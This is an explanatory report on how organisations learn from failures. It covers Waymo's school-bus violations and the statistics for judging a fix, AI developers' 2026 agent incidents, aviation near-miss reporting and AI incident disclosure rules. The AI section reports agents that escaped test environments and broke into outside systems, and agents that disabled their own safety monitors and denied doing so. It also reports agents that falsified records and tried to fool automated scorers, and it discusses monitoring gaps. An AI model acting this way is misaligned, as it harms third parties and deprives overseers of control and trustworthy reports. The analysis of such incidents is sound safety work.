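The NTSB has not yet determined why the worker answered "No". Perhaps the video was unclear, the worker misunderstood "active signals", or there was too little time to look properly. Each cause would need a different remedy, such as a better picture, a clearer question or more staff.

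Another software change that might help is to make a car stay where it is whenever its cameras detect a stop arm, even if the remote worker answers "No". The cars can reject suggestions from remote workers, according to Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). Waymo would still have to decide how certain the software must be to overrule a person, and what the car should do when neither is sure. Because a wrong "No" can endanger a child and a wrong "Yes" usually causes only a delay, Waymo could also ask a second worker to confirm every "No". However, a second worker looking at the same unclear video might make the same mistake.

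Nearly six weeks earlier, NHTSA had asked Waymo to describe the role of remote assistance around stopped school buses and how the company designs changes to the workers' interface (*Information Request ID PE25013-1*, 2025).

### Who noticed

Outsiders drew attention to the problem. NHTSA opened its first investigation on 17 October 2025 because of a media report about a Waymo car in Atlanta, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). The Atlanta incident also led Austin's school district to review its footage. An assistant chief of the district's police said in FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times* that the district's bus drivers had not reported any Waymo cars.

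Waymo's own monitoring worked to some extent. It found that on 22 September a car had slowed for a bus and then driven on too early, although this brought no citation. By October, Waymo's engineers were analysing a rise in such events. The company may have known about some of the Austin violations before the citations arrived.

NHTSA asked Waymo how it first learned of each incident. The answers could help test how well Waymo's monitoring detects violations. If Waymo had already found 18 of the 24 violations that the bus cameras recorded, for example, its monitoring would have caught 75% of them. A company cannot calculate this figure from its own monitoring alone.

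The 12 January event shows why an operator's monitoring can miss some failures. The car's log would presumably contain a stop, a question and an answer that allowed the car to go. If Waymo's monitoring treated the worker's answer as correct, it would count this as a proper stop. The cameras on the bus recorded the extended stop arms independently of the worker's answer.

Outside evidence is patchy too. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Phil Koopman, who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, points out that Austin produced most of the reports because its buses have cameras. Reports from Atlanta depended on people seeing a car break the law. A lack of reports from a city without bus cameras would therefore be weak evidence that a fix had worked.

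### The comparison with human drivers

Waymo argues that its cars are safer than human drivers. Its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said that the cars safely handle thousands of school bus encounters a week and do better around school buses than people do, and that none of the Austin events involved a collision (CBS News, *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*). When it announced the recall, Waymo also said that its cars had 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*).

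Critics reply that the cars' record around school buses is poor. Koopman roughly estimates that they may commit school bus violations ten times as often as human drivers. Waymo's 24 citations were a tiny share of the more than 7,000 that the district's police had issued to all drivers by January. But the police also said that about 98% of the drivers who received a citation in the first semester did not receive another.

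A car that illegally passes a bus without hitting anyone does not affect the crash figures, so those figures are no answer to the critics. A good overall record may be a reason to keep the cars on the road, but it does not show that Waymo has fixed this fault.

The 98% figure is not a fair comparison either. Someone who rarely meets a school bus will probably avoid a second citation even if they have learned nothing. Waymo receives the citations for its whole fleet, so if it had 100 cars that each carried the same risk as one average driver, it would receive citations 100 times as fast as that driver. There is still good reason to treat the fleet as one driver when judging a fix, because the cars share software and a fault in it can appear in all of them.

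A fair comparison would use violations per encounter with a stopped school bus, for both Waymo's cars and human drivers in the same places. NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each of its cars had met a stopped school bus, which is the count needed to calculate Waymo's rate. The human drivers' rate may well be high, since five of the six vehicles that passed the bus on 12 January were ordinary passenger vehicles.

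### The rule of three

In November 2026 Waymo said it had received no citations since March, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Statisticians use a simple method called the rule of three to work out how much a run without failures can show.

Suppose a car has the same chance *p* of illegally passing a bus at every encounter, and that one encounter does not affect the next. The chance of getting through one encounter without a violation is 1 − *p*, so the chance of *n* clean encounters in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance of happening:

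(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*. So *np* is about 3, and the upper limit is about 3/*n*.

After 300 encounters without a violation, an organisation can rule out, with 95% confidence, only violation rates above about 1% (3/300). If the true rate were 0.5%, 300 clean encounters in a row would still happen 22% of the time. At 3,000 encounters a week, that rate would mean 15 violations a week.

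The same rule works for time if the number of encounters stays about the same each week. Before the update, Waymo's cars committed about 1.5 violations a week in Austin. Two weeks without a violation would rule out that rate, because 3 divided by 2 is 1.5. To show that the rate had fallen by at least 90%, to 0.15 a week or less, the district would need 20 weeks without a violation, which is more than half a school year.

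Waymo's run without citations had lasted roughly 20 school weeks by early November 2026, excluding the summer holiday. This would be good evidence of a large improvement if its cars were meeting as many buses in Austin as before and the district was still catching violations as reliably. However, the claim is Waymo's own, and Bot Mutiny could not check it. The run also doesn't show that the November 2025 update was enough, because violations occurred after it. Later changes, which Waymo described only as "significant improvements", would deserve part of any credit.

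The limit of 3/*n* is too low if people miss some failures. If cameras caught only half the violations, 300 encounters without a recorded violation would rule out only rates above about 2%.

The encounters also have to be comparable. If 270 of the 300 took place on quiet streets and 30 on busy roads like East Oltorf Street, the limit for busy roads alone would be about 10%. If many encounters involved the same bus at the same stop, they would not be independent, so 300 of them would provide less evidence than 300 at different stops.

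A test in a car park has the same weakness. In early December the district lent Waymo seven buses for four hours, and Waymo brought two cars. A district official described this as a test of the software, while Waymo called it data collection. More violations followed. Even 100 clean approaches would have left an upper limit of 3% on the failure rate, and would have shown little about how the cars would behave on a road where other drivers were passing the bus.

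A software update weakens the evidence because the new version may behave differently. If a car had 200 clean encounters before an update and 100 after it, the limit for the new version alone is 3%, not the 1% given by counting all 300. According to Waymo, the features that keep its cars from blocking other vehicles had existed for some time but caused this fault only after a release changed the software's predictions. The fleet had driven more than 100 million miles by July 2025, but those miles could not reveal a fault introduced by a later release.

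Moving to a new city can also weaken the evidence, because the roads and the lights on the buses may differ. After any change, a company can still use its earlier evidence, but only if it has reason to think the change hasn't affected the relevant behaviour, for instance because it has rerun recorded encounters, including the failures, with the new version.

### What to settle before installing a fix

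An organisation can judge a fix more easily if it decides five things in advance. The table applies them to Waymo's November update, and its last column gives suggestions.

| Check | What happened | What would have made the fix easier to judge |
|---|---|---|
| A stated cause | Waymo identified a software fault and linked 12 citations to it | An explanation of the other violations too |
| A predicted change | Waymo assured the district that updates were in place to resolve the issue | Separate predictions for violations caused by this fault and for all violations |
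| A count of exposures | Waymo spoke of "thousands" of encounters a week | The number of stopped buses that cars met in each city, by software version |
| An outside source of evidence | The district's cameras recorded violations | A routine comparison of the camera footage with Waymo's logs |
| A condition for stopping | Waymo declined the district's request to stop at bus hours | For example, keeping away from bus routes at those hours after two violations in four weeks by updated cars |

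Two separate predictions would help show what went wrong if violations continued. If an updated car drove off because the software still treated it as blocking the bus, the repair failed and engineers need to correct the software again. If it drove off because of a remote worker's answer, the repair may have worked, but Waymo's explanation of the problem was incomplete and engineers also need to look at the remote workers' task.

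The prediction should also cover how the fix will affect the people it is supposed to help. Correcting the cyclosporine alert described earlier, for example, did not significantly reduce the number of alerts. A hospital that checked only whether the rule now worked would have missed this.

The best time to agree on a condition for stopping is before anything goes wrong, because afterwards the company has to weigh lost income against a risk that it may believe it has already fixed. NHTSA asked Waymo which of its procedures could lead to grounding the fleet. Koopman suggests that people outside the company should take part in such decisions.

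The strongest argument against stopping is that it could cause harm. If Waymo's cars do injure fewer people than human drivers, taking them off the road for more than eight hours every school day could lead to more injuries, because some passengers would travel in cars driven by people. But a company does not have to choose between full service and none. Waymo could have put safety drivers in the cars or used bus-tracking apps to keep the cars away from buses, as Koopman points out.

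Safety drivers would also help Waymo find out whether the fix worked. If its cars avoided school buses, they would commit no violations, but Waymo would have no encounters in which to test the fix. With a trained driver ready to brake, the cars could keep meeting buses, and Waymo could count each time the driver had to step in as a failure of the fix.

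## What have AI developers learned from their own agents' incidents?

Like Waymo, OpenAI repaired a system, resumed work and then found that it had not fixed the whole problem. In July 2026, AI agents that the company was testing for hacking ability broke out of their isolated test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Days earlier, OpenAI had rebuilt an internal service that the agents were misusing.

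### Who knew what before the break-in

The table draws on OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and a longer technical report the company published the same day. The message board was a place in OpenAI's own systems where agents that should have been working separately left messages for each other.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent using the message board, and cases of agents reaching the internet without permission |
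| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Staff on call trace it to a hacking test and the message board, and advise that the test does not have to stop |
| 4–5 July | The agents' activity brings down the internal service, and OpenAI opens a security incident |
| 6–7 July | OpenAI brings a rebuilt service online and resumes the tests |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and start a new message board |
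| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that it has had a break-in |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to find out whether its own data is affected |
| 19–21 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to its own agents. It tells Hugging Face, and then the public |

One team had seen the message board in late May, and the staff on call found it again on 27 June. But according to OpenAI, the leaders who dealt with the failure in early July did not know about the board or understand what the agents' messages meant. They therefore rebuilt the service to fix the security holes they could see. The rebuild also happened to clear the board, which removed the clearest sign of the larger problem from the live system before the leaders had understood it.

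Better communication might not have stopped the test. The staff on call knew about the message board and still thought the test could continue. OpenAI does not explain why, but alarming activity may seem normal in a test of hacking ability. If the staff had told the leaders everything they knew and said they saw no reason to stop, the leaders might well have agreed.

The repair was single-loop learning, because it closed known security holes but did not re-examine the assumptions behind the tests. One was that OpenAI could safely run agents without its usual safeguards as long as the test environment contained them. Another was that the tasks were suitable, but no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some may be impossible. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that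 some model had solved. Rebuilding the service did nothing about agents that kept looking for a way round tasks they could not solve.

The warnings are easier to see in a table that ends with a break-in than they were at the time. OpenAI's two accounts also differ on how much blame the company accepts. The shorter one states that some early signals "should" have triggered an earlier response. The technical report states that they "could" have, which leaves open whether the staff made a reasonable decision with what they knew.

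### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI now expects staff who receive one of the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Of the changes OpenAI made, this one best fits the events of 27 June, when the test continued because nobody saw a good enough reason to stop it. The new rule would have required staff to justify continuing the test by ruling out a problem, but only if the system had rated the alert as severe enough.

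OpenAI is also writing rules on which behaviour staff must escalate, which teams must respond and who can approve a restart. It is isolating its tests more strictly and training agents to stop when a task is broken or impossible. It paused some of its training to do this work, and at the end of August its largest planned training run was still on hold. Several of the measures were also unfinished then, including a framework for rating severity and a tool for halting tests across the company, both of which the technical report lists under "changes made".

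OpenAI now requires automated monitoring of the reasoning its most capable models write down as they work, whenever they use tools in training or tests. It already monitored many training runs and most of its internal coding work this way, but not the tests that led to its agents' break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

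This check is useful but easy to pass, because during its investigation OpenAI had already improved its monitors' ability to find the kinds of behaviour involved in this incident. A harder test would plant other kinds of misbehaviour that the monitors' builders had not seen. The monitors also depend on how much a model reveals in its written reasoning. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI found its next model, Astra, reveals substantially less.

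More recent failures have involved the monitoring itself. NDTV's *OpenAI Says 2 Of Its AI Agents Disabled Their Own Safety Monitors* reports that on 3 October an agent doing an internal coding job switched off alerts meant for the security team, and three days later another agent removed its own monitor and denied having done so. OpenAI had also seen agents launch software with the monitoring switched off, and had no "satisfying explanation" for the behaviour. These cases show that the monitoring has gaps, but without a count of all the agents' jobs, they don't show whether misbehaviour has become more or less common since July.

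### What outside investigators could examine

OpenAI invited METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI systems, to study the agents' behaviour. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at the company. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

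METR also examined why the agents attacked. It found that they had already worked out how to produce the answers to their tasks, and that they mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. Hiding the answers better would therefore leave that motive in place. The agents also acted as though the scorer would check how they had got each answer, but OpenAI's version did not.

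METR found that agents had falsified part of the record of their own actions in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. The cases it found were small experiments, but it could not rule out having missed others. OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its scorers and monitors see. The two findings are hard to reconcile unless they concern different logs, and METR had not seen OpenAI's report before publishing its own. A company that wants to learn from its agents' logs needs to know which logs the agents can alter.

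In July, METR had set out what independent investigators need after an incident like this, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The table compares METR's recommendations with the access it got.

| What METR recommends | What METR had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Running all the models involved | It could use one of them, but not the model behind most of the attack |
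| Complete records of the incident | About 1,300 transcripts, covering the vast majority of agents that used the main message board from 7 to 13 July |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations in some depth with nine researchers |
| Tracing the behaviour back to training | Outside the agreed scope |
| Assessing whether the planned fixes address the causes | Outside the agreed scope |

The agreement also excluded the events in May, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked and how the company had investigated. METR's report is therefore good evidence of what the agents did in one week of July, but not of whether OpenAI understood its earlier mistakes or chose the right remedies.

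OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. METR states that, except where the report notes it, the company removed nothing important to its conclusions. METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models, mostly because the transcripts were so long that it needed AI to read them. It acknowledges that it did not want to discourage companies from inviting investigators and that this influenced some decisions about drafting and redaction, but it stands by its findings.

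The original plan gave METR's investigators two days on site and a selection of about 285 transcripts. When METR pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them many more transcripts. The company also said that its own researchers had no access to the main model, which it had locked away after the incident.

### Anthropic searches its own records

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July led Anthropic to look for similar cases involving its Claude models. It started two days later and reviewed 141,006 test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during hacking tests. The earliest dated from April. Anthropic managed to reach two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the access.

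The three incidents involved only six runs. Anthropic had previously reviewed samples of transcripts from most of its tests. If it had picked 1% of its test runs at random, the chance of including any of the six would have been about 6%. A company has to search all of its transcripts to find events this rare.

Anthropic's first review of 141,006 runs missed a batch of transcripts, which the company found in August while collecting material for METR. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* reports that the batch contained a fourth incident, in which a Claude model broke into another organisation's system in January. A company could reduce the risk of missing transcripts by comparing its list of them with a separate record of its tests, such as the bills for computing time.

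Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (getting an AI system to act as its developers intend). Because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the contractor that built the tests, the test machines were connected to the internet, although the models had been told in their instructions that the machines were not. A social network company that used Irregular reported a similar mistake, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

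A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed the incidents to an operational security failure and two alignment problems. One was motivated reasoning, as when a model explained away signs that its target was real. The other was a willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task.

By then, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had reported another case. On 4 August it said that a Claude model had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of the institute's tests. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so a wrongly connected machine could not have been the cause. Anthropic does not say that this case changed its mind, but its new explanation fits the case better than the old one.

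If the open connection had been the only cause, Anthropic could have fixed the problem by checking its test machines. But a model that explains away signs of danger could also do harm in ordinary work, where it often needs the internet. Anthropic's revision was only a partial reversal. In July it had already criticised one model's behaviour, and it had described both alignment problems in documents about earlier models. It therefore knew about these tendencies before it found the incidents, but had not protected its tests against them.

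Anthropic now uses software that blocks attempts to escape from a test, ends the task and alerts a person. It also asks the organisations that test its models to state limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than tell the model that it has no access. If somebody has connected the machine by mistake, the instruction still applies, but a model told that it has no access may treat real systems as part of the exercise.

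Under the same guidance, testers should confirm that every task is solvable. In the January incident, the model had made its own task impossible and tried to give up, but a flaw in the test prevented it from stopping. OpenAI's unsolved tasks point to the same danger. Both companies had also monitored their tests less closely than other uses of their models, even though they ran the models with the fewest safeguards in tests.

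### Valid warnings that reviewers dismissed

Anthropic suspects its models learned some of this behaviour in training. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and receives a reward when it succeeds. If a task is impossible, or if the model can get the reward by cheating, training can teach it to cheat. Anthropic uses automated monitors to find such tasks, and a person decides what to do about each flagged task.

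By spring 2026 Anthropic was creating training tasks faster than it could check them. In April it stopped all changes for about a month, rebuilt its review process and flagged more than 10% of the task environments in use. It put these back only after they had been fixed. Even so, it found that reviewers had sometimes dismissed valid warnings as false alarms, which left flawed tasks in training longer than necessary.

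Each of these dismissals was a mistaken override, like a doctor dismissing a correct allergy alert. Anthropic is tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning and expects to make the warnings more precise. It needs to do both, because stricter criteria alone would give busy reviewers more work for each warning.

Anthropic does not report how many warnings its reviewers dismissed or how many of those were valid. It could estimate the valid share by doing a blinded second review of a random sample.

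The company did test its theory about the cause. It trained a model on 80 real task environments that allowed cheating and then put it in simulations based partly on the summer's incidents. The model tended to break out of its simulated test environment and attack other systems. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, did not misbehave to the same degree.

Anthropic changed the suspected cause and observed the effect, which is better evidence than an explanation that only fits past events. But the experiment used a higher concentration of flawed tasks than normal training does, so it does not show how much the flawed tasks in normal training contributed to the real incidents. Anthropic does not think that cheating in training was the only cause.

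### Misbehaviour that was not a security incident

Another group of OpenAI's agents had exchanged messages on a dormant German wiki for software developers, leaving roughly 17,000 posts. Outside researchers made this public on 4 September, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). They found that the posts had begun in late May. Visitors from OpenAI's network first appeared on 21 June, and the posts stopped the next day. This suggests that nearly three weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, somebody at the company knew agents were communicating on an outside website.

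The next day, OpenAI explained why it had not disclosed the episode. It said it had treated misalignment, meaning behaviour that its developers did not intend, mainly as a research question and had described examples in research publications. The wiki posts seemed similar to behaviour it had already described. By contrast, it treated the break-in at Hugging Face as a security incident and disclosed its role one day after making the connection. OpenAI admitted that neither it nor other AI developers had a clear standard for reporting misalignment that does not look like a traditional security incident. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* prints the statement in full.

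How a company categorises an event also affects who hears about it. Treating it as a security incident brings in people who can stop a test. If it is treated as an example for a research publication, those people may hear about it months later, if at all. This may have hindered the late-May warning. The technical report acknowledges that such behaviour does not always fit the usual categories.

On 16 September OpenAI published a framework for disclosing misalignment, along with six cases. Any employee can now flag a case for publication, according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*. Senior safety and alignment leaders decide whether to investigate further, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. The company can publish a case before finding a complete fix, so other developers can look for the same problem sooner.

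By mid-October, OpenAI had published 19 cases. Most had happened in May or June, and OpenAI found or published them months later, according to Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI*. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, notes that OpenAI rated two of the last four as critical. In one of these, an agent took 24 years of data on hospital beds from a government website without permission. The AI model that graded the agent's work did not consistently flag what the agent had done.

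Disclosure seems to have become faster. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* reports that OpenAI discovered three of the first six cases on 25 May, so it took nearly four months to publish them. It took at most about two and a half weeks to report the two agents that interfered with their monitoring in early October, but two recent cases are too few to establish a trend.

The 19 cases cannot show how often OpenAI's agents misbehave, and the company warns against using them that way. It gives priority to new mechanisms, meaningful changes in known behaviour and findings that challenge assumptions about safety, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (2026). These criteria are sensible for helping other developers, who learn little from the tenth example of the same failure. But readers need to know about repeat failures to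 judge whether a fix has worked. Under these criteria, OpenAI could leave out a repeat unless it decided that it challenged an assumption about the fix.

### Two accounts of one event

In October 2026, Trajectory Labs, an evaluation firm, was testing agents when they tried to break into the live website of Epoch AI, a research group, and impersonated its staff. Both organisations published reports on the same day in November. Neely (2026) summarises the reports in *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator*.

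Trajectory Labs had given the agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. After discovering the problem, it redirected them to a copy of the website, but they twice returned to the real one. As with OpenAI's rebuilt service, the firm had changed what the agents could access while they were still looking for answers that did not exist.

In its report, Trajectory Labs described its own failures, including a gap in oversight when a manager went on medical leave. Epoch AI could not have discovered that gap from its website's logs. Epoch AI described the event from the receiving end and proposed that testers get informed consent beforehand, monitor actively during a test and report fully afterwards. A tester that studied only its own mistakes might have improved its monitoring without asking whether Epoch AI had agreed to take part.

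Neely, a technology adviser, argues that OpenAI and Hugging Face each had a reason to be honest because each knew the other would publish. He acknowledges that two reports are weak evidence and that both organisations had reputations to protect, but a second account makes it harder to leave out what both sides saw. Hugging Face published a detailed analysis, with code and evidence from its systems, four weeks before OpenAI's full report. OpenAI's report contained no code and left out the instructions it had given the agents, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. Other developers would find those instructions useful, since Anthropic concluded that the wording of its own instructions had contributed to its incidents.

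A second organisation's account of an incident is less useful for understanding decisions made inside a company. Hugging Face could record what the agents did on its servers but could not know that a team at OpenAI had seen a warning in May.

### How far to trust the companies' own accounts

The companies have given good reasons to take their claims of learning seriously. OpenAI delayed valuable research and published facts that make it look careless, such as the advice not to stop the test in June. Anthropic searched for incidents that the affected organisations had not noticed, and later replaced one of its explanations with one less favourable to its models. It has also given METR wide access to transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks, according to SecurityWeek.

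Outsiders were the first to report much of what the public knows about OpenAI's agents. The company acknowledged some incidents only after others had reported them, according to Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach*, and it describes its first published cases as an incomplete set. It has since told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and expects to spend months reviewing about 50 petabytes of data, according to Mint's *OpenAI Warns of Rogue AI Agents Targeting Over 100 Organisations*. The number of known incidents may keep rising even if the agents now behave better, because OpenAI is still finding old cases.

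Disclosure was also voluntary. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, told Fortune that the US transparency laws passed so far would not have covered these events.

A dispute in October raised doubts about whether OpenAI's staff could speak freely. On 9 October, the company announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The three reject this account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was part of his job. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared OpenAI's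 communication about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

The public evidence does not settle who is right. A company has to protect some information even from evaluators it trusts, such as details of unfixed security holes. But an employee who sees colleagues lose their jobs after a disagreement about contact with METR may become more cautious, even if OpenAI had good grounds to dismiss them. The hospital research described earlier suggests that fear of the consequences matters most for near misses, which are the events OpenAI most needs its employees to report.

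OpenAI could make its position easier to judge by publishing its rules on what staff may tell outside evaluators and the number of cases employees flag each month. If that number fell after October while the automated monitors kept finding as many cases as before, fear would become a more likely explanation.

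## How do lessons pass from one organisation to another?

American aviation had to overcome the same fear of speaking up when it set up a way for airlines to learn from each other's near misses. On 1 December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood an air traffic control instruction while approaching Dulles airport in Virginia, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

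The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, paid NASA to run the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). The system opened in April 1976. NASA does not license or punish pilots, so people had less reason to fear telling it about their mistakes.

### How the aviation system works

Anyone can send a report, although most come from people who work in aviation, such as pilots, cabin crew, air traffic controllers and mechanics. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes what happens next:

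1. Two analysts read the report within five working days. If something is unclear, an analyst may phone the person who sent it.
2. If the report describes a hazard, NASA sends an alert to an organisation that can deal with it, such as an airport. The alert does not identify the reporter.
3. NASA returns the part of the form with the reporter's name as a receipt, and destroys the original report.
4. Some reports, with all names removed, go into a public database. NASA also prints extracts in a monthly newsletter.

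In 2023, for example, NASA passed on a concern about taxiway markings at Los Angeles airport. The airport replied that it would enlarge a painted X and move it closer to the runway, so that crews would not mistake the area for one in use.

Pilots also have a personal reason to report. According to the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), a pilot who has broken a rule will not face a fine or a suspended licence if four conditions hold:

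- The pilot broke the rule by accident.
- The case does not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
- The pilot sent NASA a report within 10 days of the event, or of the date when the pilot should have known about it.

The FAA can still record that the pilot broke the rule if it hears about the event from someone else. But it does not ask NASA for the reports or use them as evidence, except reports about crimes and accidents, which NASA passes to the authorities with names included.

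### What AI-assisted work lacks

Most people who work with AI have no body like NASA to report to. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for collecting near misses with AI. MITRE, a non-profit, opened a confidential reporting site in 2025, but it concentrates on malicious acts such as tampering with a model or cloning a voice, according to Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up*. A clerk who keeps finding false statements in AI drafts has no malicious act to report.

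Promising these people protection would also be harder. The FAA can waive a pilot's penalty because the FAA would be the one imposing it. A nurse who follows an AI tool's wrong advice may have to answer to the hospital, a licensing board and a court, and none of them can make promises for the others.

Pilots also have more to gain from immunity than caseworkers do. A controller may have seen the aircraft leave its course, so the FAA could hear about the mistake anyway, and filing a report protects the pilot for little effort. If a caseworker misses an AI error, there may be no other witness, and the caseworker may not know that there is anything to report.

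Airlines share runways, charts and procedures, so a warning about the approach to Dulles was useful to every crew that flew there. Workplaces that use the same AI software can differ much more. Heber City and Summit County ran the same police software with different settings, so a warning from one might not have applied to the other. A useful warning about an AI tool therefore has to include the tool's version and settings, and describe how staff were using it.

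### What the public collections count

Without a confidential reporting system, organisations can look up others' AI failures in public databases. The two best known are the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor of AI incidents.

| | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as an incident | An alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment that involves an AI system | An event in which AI directly or indirectly led to harm, such as injury, damage or a violation of rights |
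| Near misses | Included | Not incidents, though the monitor also lists hazards |
| How cases enter | People submit reports, and editors curate them | Software groups news stories about the same event |

The two methods produce very different numbers of incidents. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) combined these databases with a third, the AIAAIC Repository, and removed duplicates and events that had caused no harm or had not involved AI. Of the 9,001 remaining incidents, 6,129 came from the OECD monitor and 2,872 from the other two together. Software can find many news stories but cannot find an event that nobody wrote about, so the OECD monitor's larger count does not make it more complete in every respect.

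Much of what gets into the incident databases depends on press coverage. Journalists are more likely to hear about a famous company's chatbot than a small supplier's scheduling tool, and more likely to write about a police report in which an officer turns into a frog than one with a wrong date. Allmendinger and colleagues warn that the databases overrepresent large, English-speaking companies. The AI Incident Database also accepts reports from the public, but people can only report events they know about, and near misses inside an office rarely become known outside it.

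It is also unclear whether a repeated failure should count as one incident or many, a question Sidhu and colleagues leave open. Waymo's 24 recorded school bus violations in Austin could be one entry or 24, and the choice would change a chart of incidents per year.

These collections are still useful as a source of examples. A police department that is about to buy report-writing software can learn from the frog story that background sound can end up in a draft. But it can't use the number of entries to compare two products, because neither database records how often people use each product.

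### What companies tell investors

Companies know about failures that never reach the press, and publicly traded US companies must disclose in their filings any risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. Chincholikar and Chawla (2026), in *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, tested whether AI incidents appear in these filings. They started with 1,389 incidents from the AI Incident Database, dated 2019 to 2026, and could match 307 of them to 21 of these companies. They then searched each company's filings from the 12 months after each incident.

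| What the filings contained | Incidents |
|---|---|
| A description of the incident itself | 4 |
| A related legal consequence, but not the incident itself | 3 |
| Neither of these | 300 |

For 278 of the 300 incidents, the company had written something general about AI risks, but the wording matched both the technology and the kind of harm in only 84.

The incidents that companies disclosed tended to have affected their accounts or led to formal legal action. Two were linked to costs of about $304 million at Zillow, a property company, and $478 million at Cruise, General Motors' self-driving car business. Severity alone seemed to matter less. Companies disclosed only 2 of the 42 most severe incidents, although with so few disclosures the study could easily have missed a real effect of severity.

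The 300 missing incidents do not show that companies broke the law, because securities law protects investors. An event that badly hurts one person may have no noticeable effect on the finances of a company as large as Alphabet, which accounted for 86 of the 307 incidents. The study also covers only incidents already public, so it cannot show what companies do about failures outsiders have not discovered.

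Allmendinger and colleagues used a more lenient test, checking whether the filings mentioned the same type of risk. Even so, for half of the 1,901 incidents they could match, the company mentioned that type of risk neither before the event nor in its next filing. Where the company had already mentioned the risk, it left the passage unchanged after 45% of incidents and made only general edits after another 44%. Another organisation could learn from these filings that a company worries about AI errors, but seldom how an error happened or what the company changed.

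### What the law requires companies to report

Three laws set deadlines for reporting AI incidents to the authorities. The table is based on the definitions that Sidhu and colleagues compare, and gives the date each duty starts.

| Law | Who has to report | What they have to report | Deadline | Does it apply in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death, 15 days otherwise | Largely postponed |
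| California's SB 53 | Developers of the most powerful "frontier" models | Death or injury from stolen or altered model weights or from loss of control, harm from a catastrophic risk, or certain kinds of deception by a model | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Yes, since 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models | The same events as in California | 72 hours | No, it starts on 1 January 2027 |

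Article 73 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to postpone the main rules on high-risk systems to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. Until then, Article 73 should have little to apply to. Article 55 already requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents.

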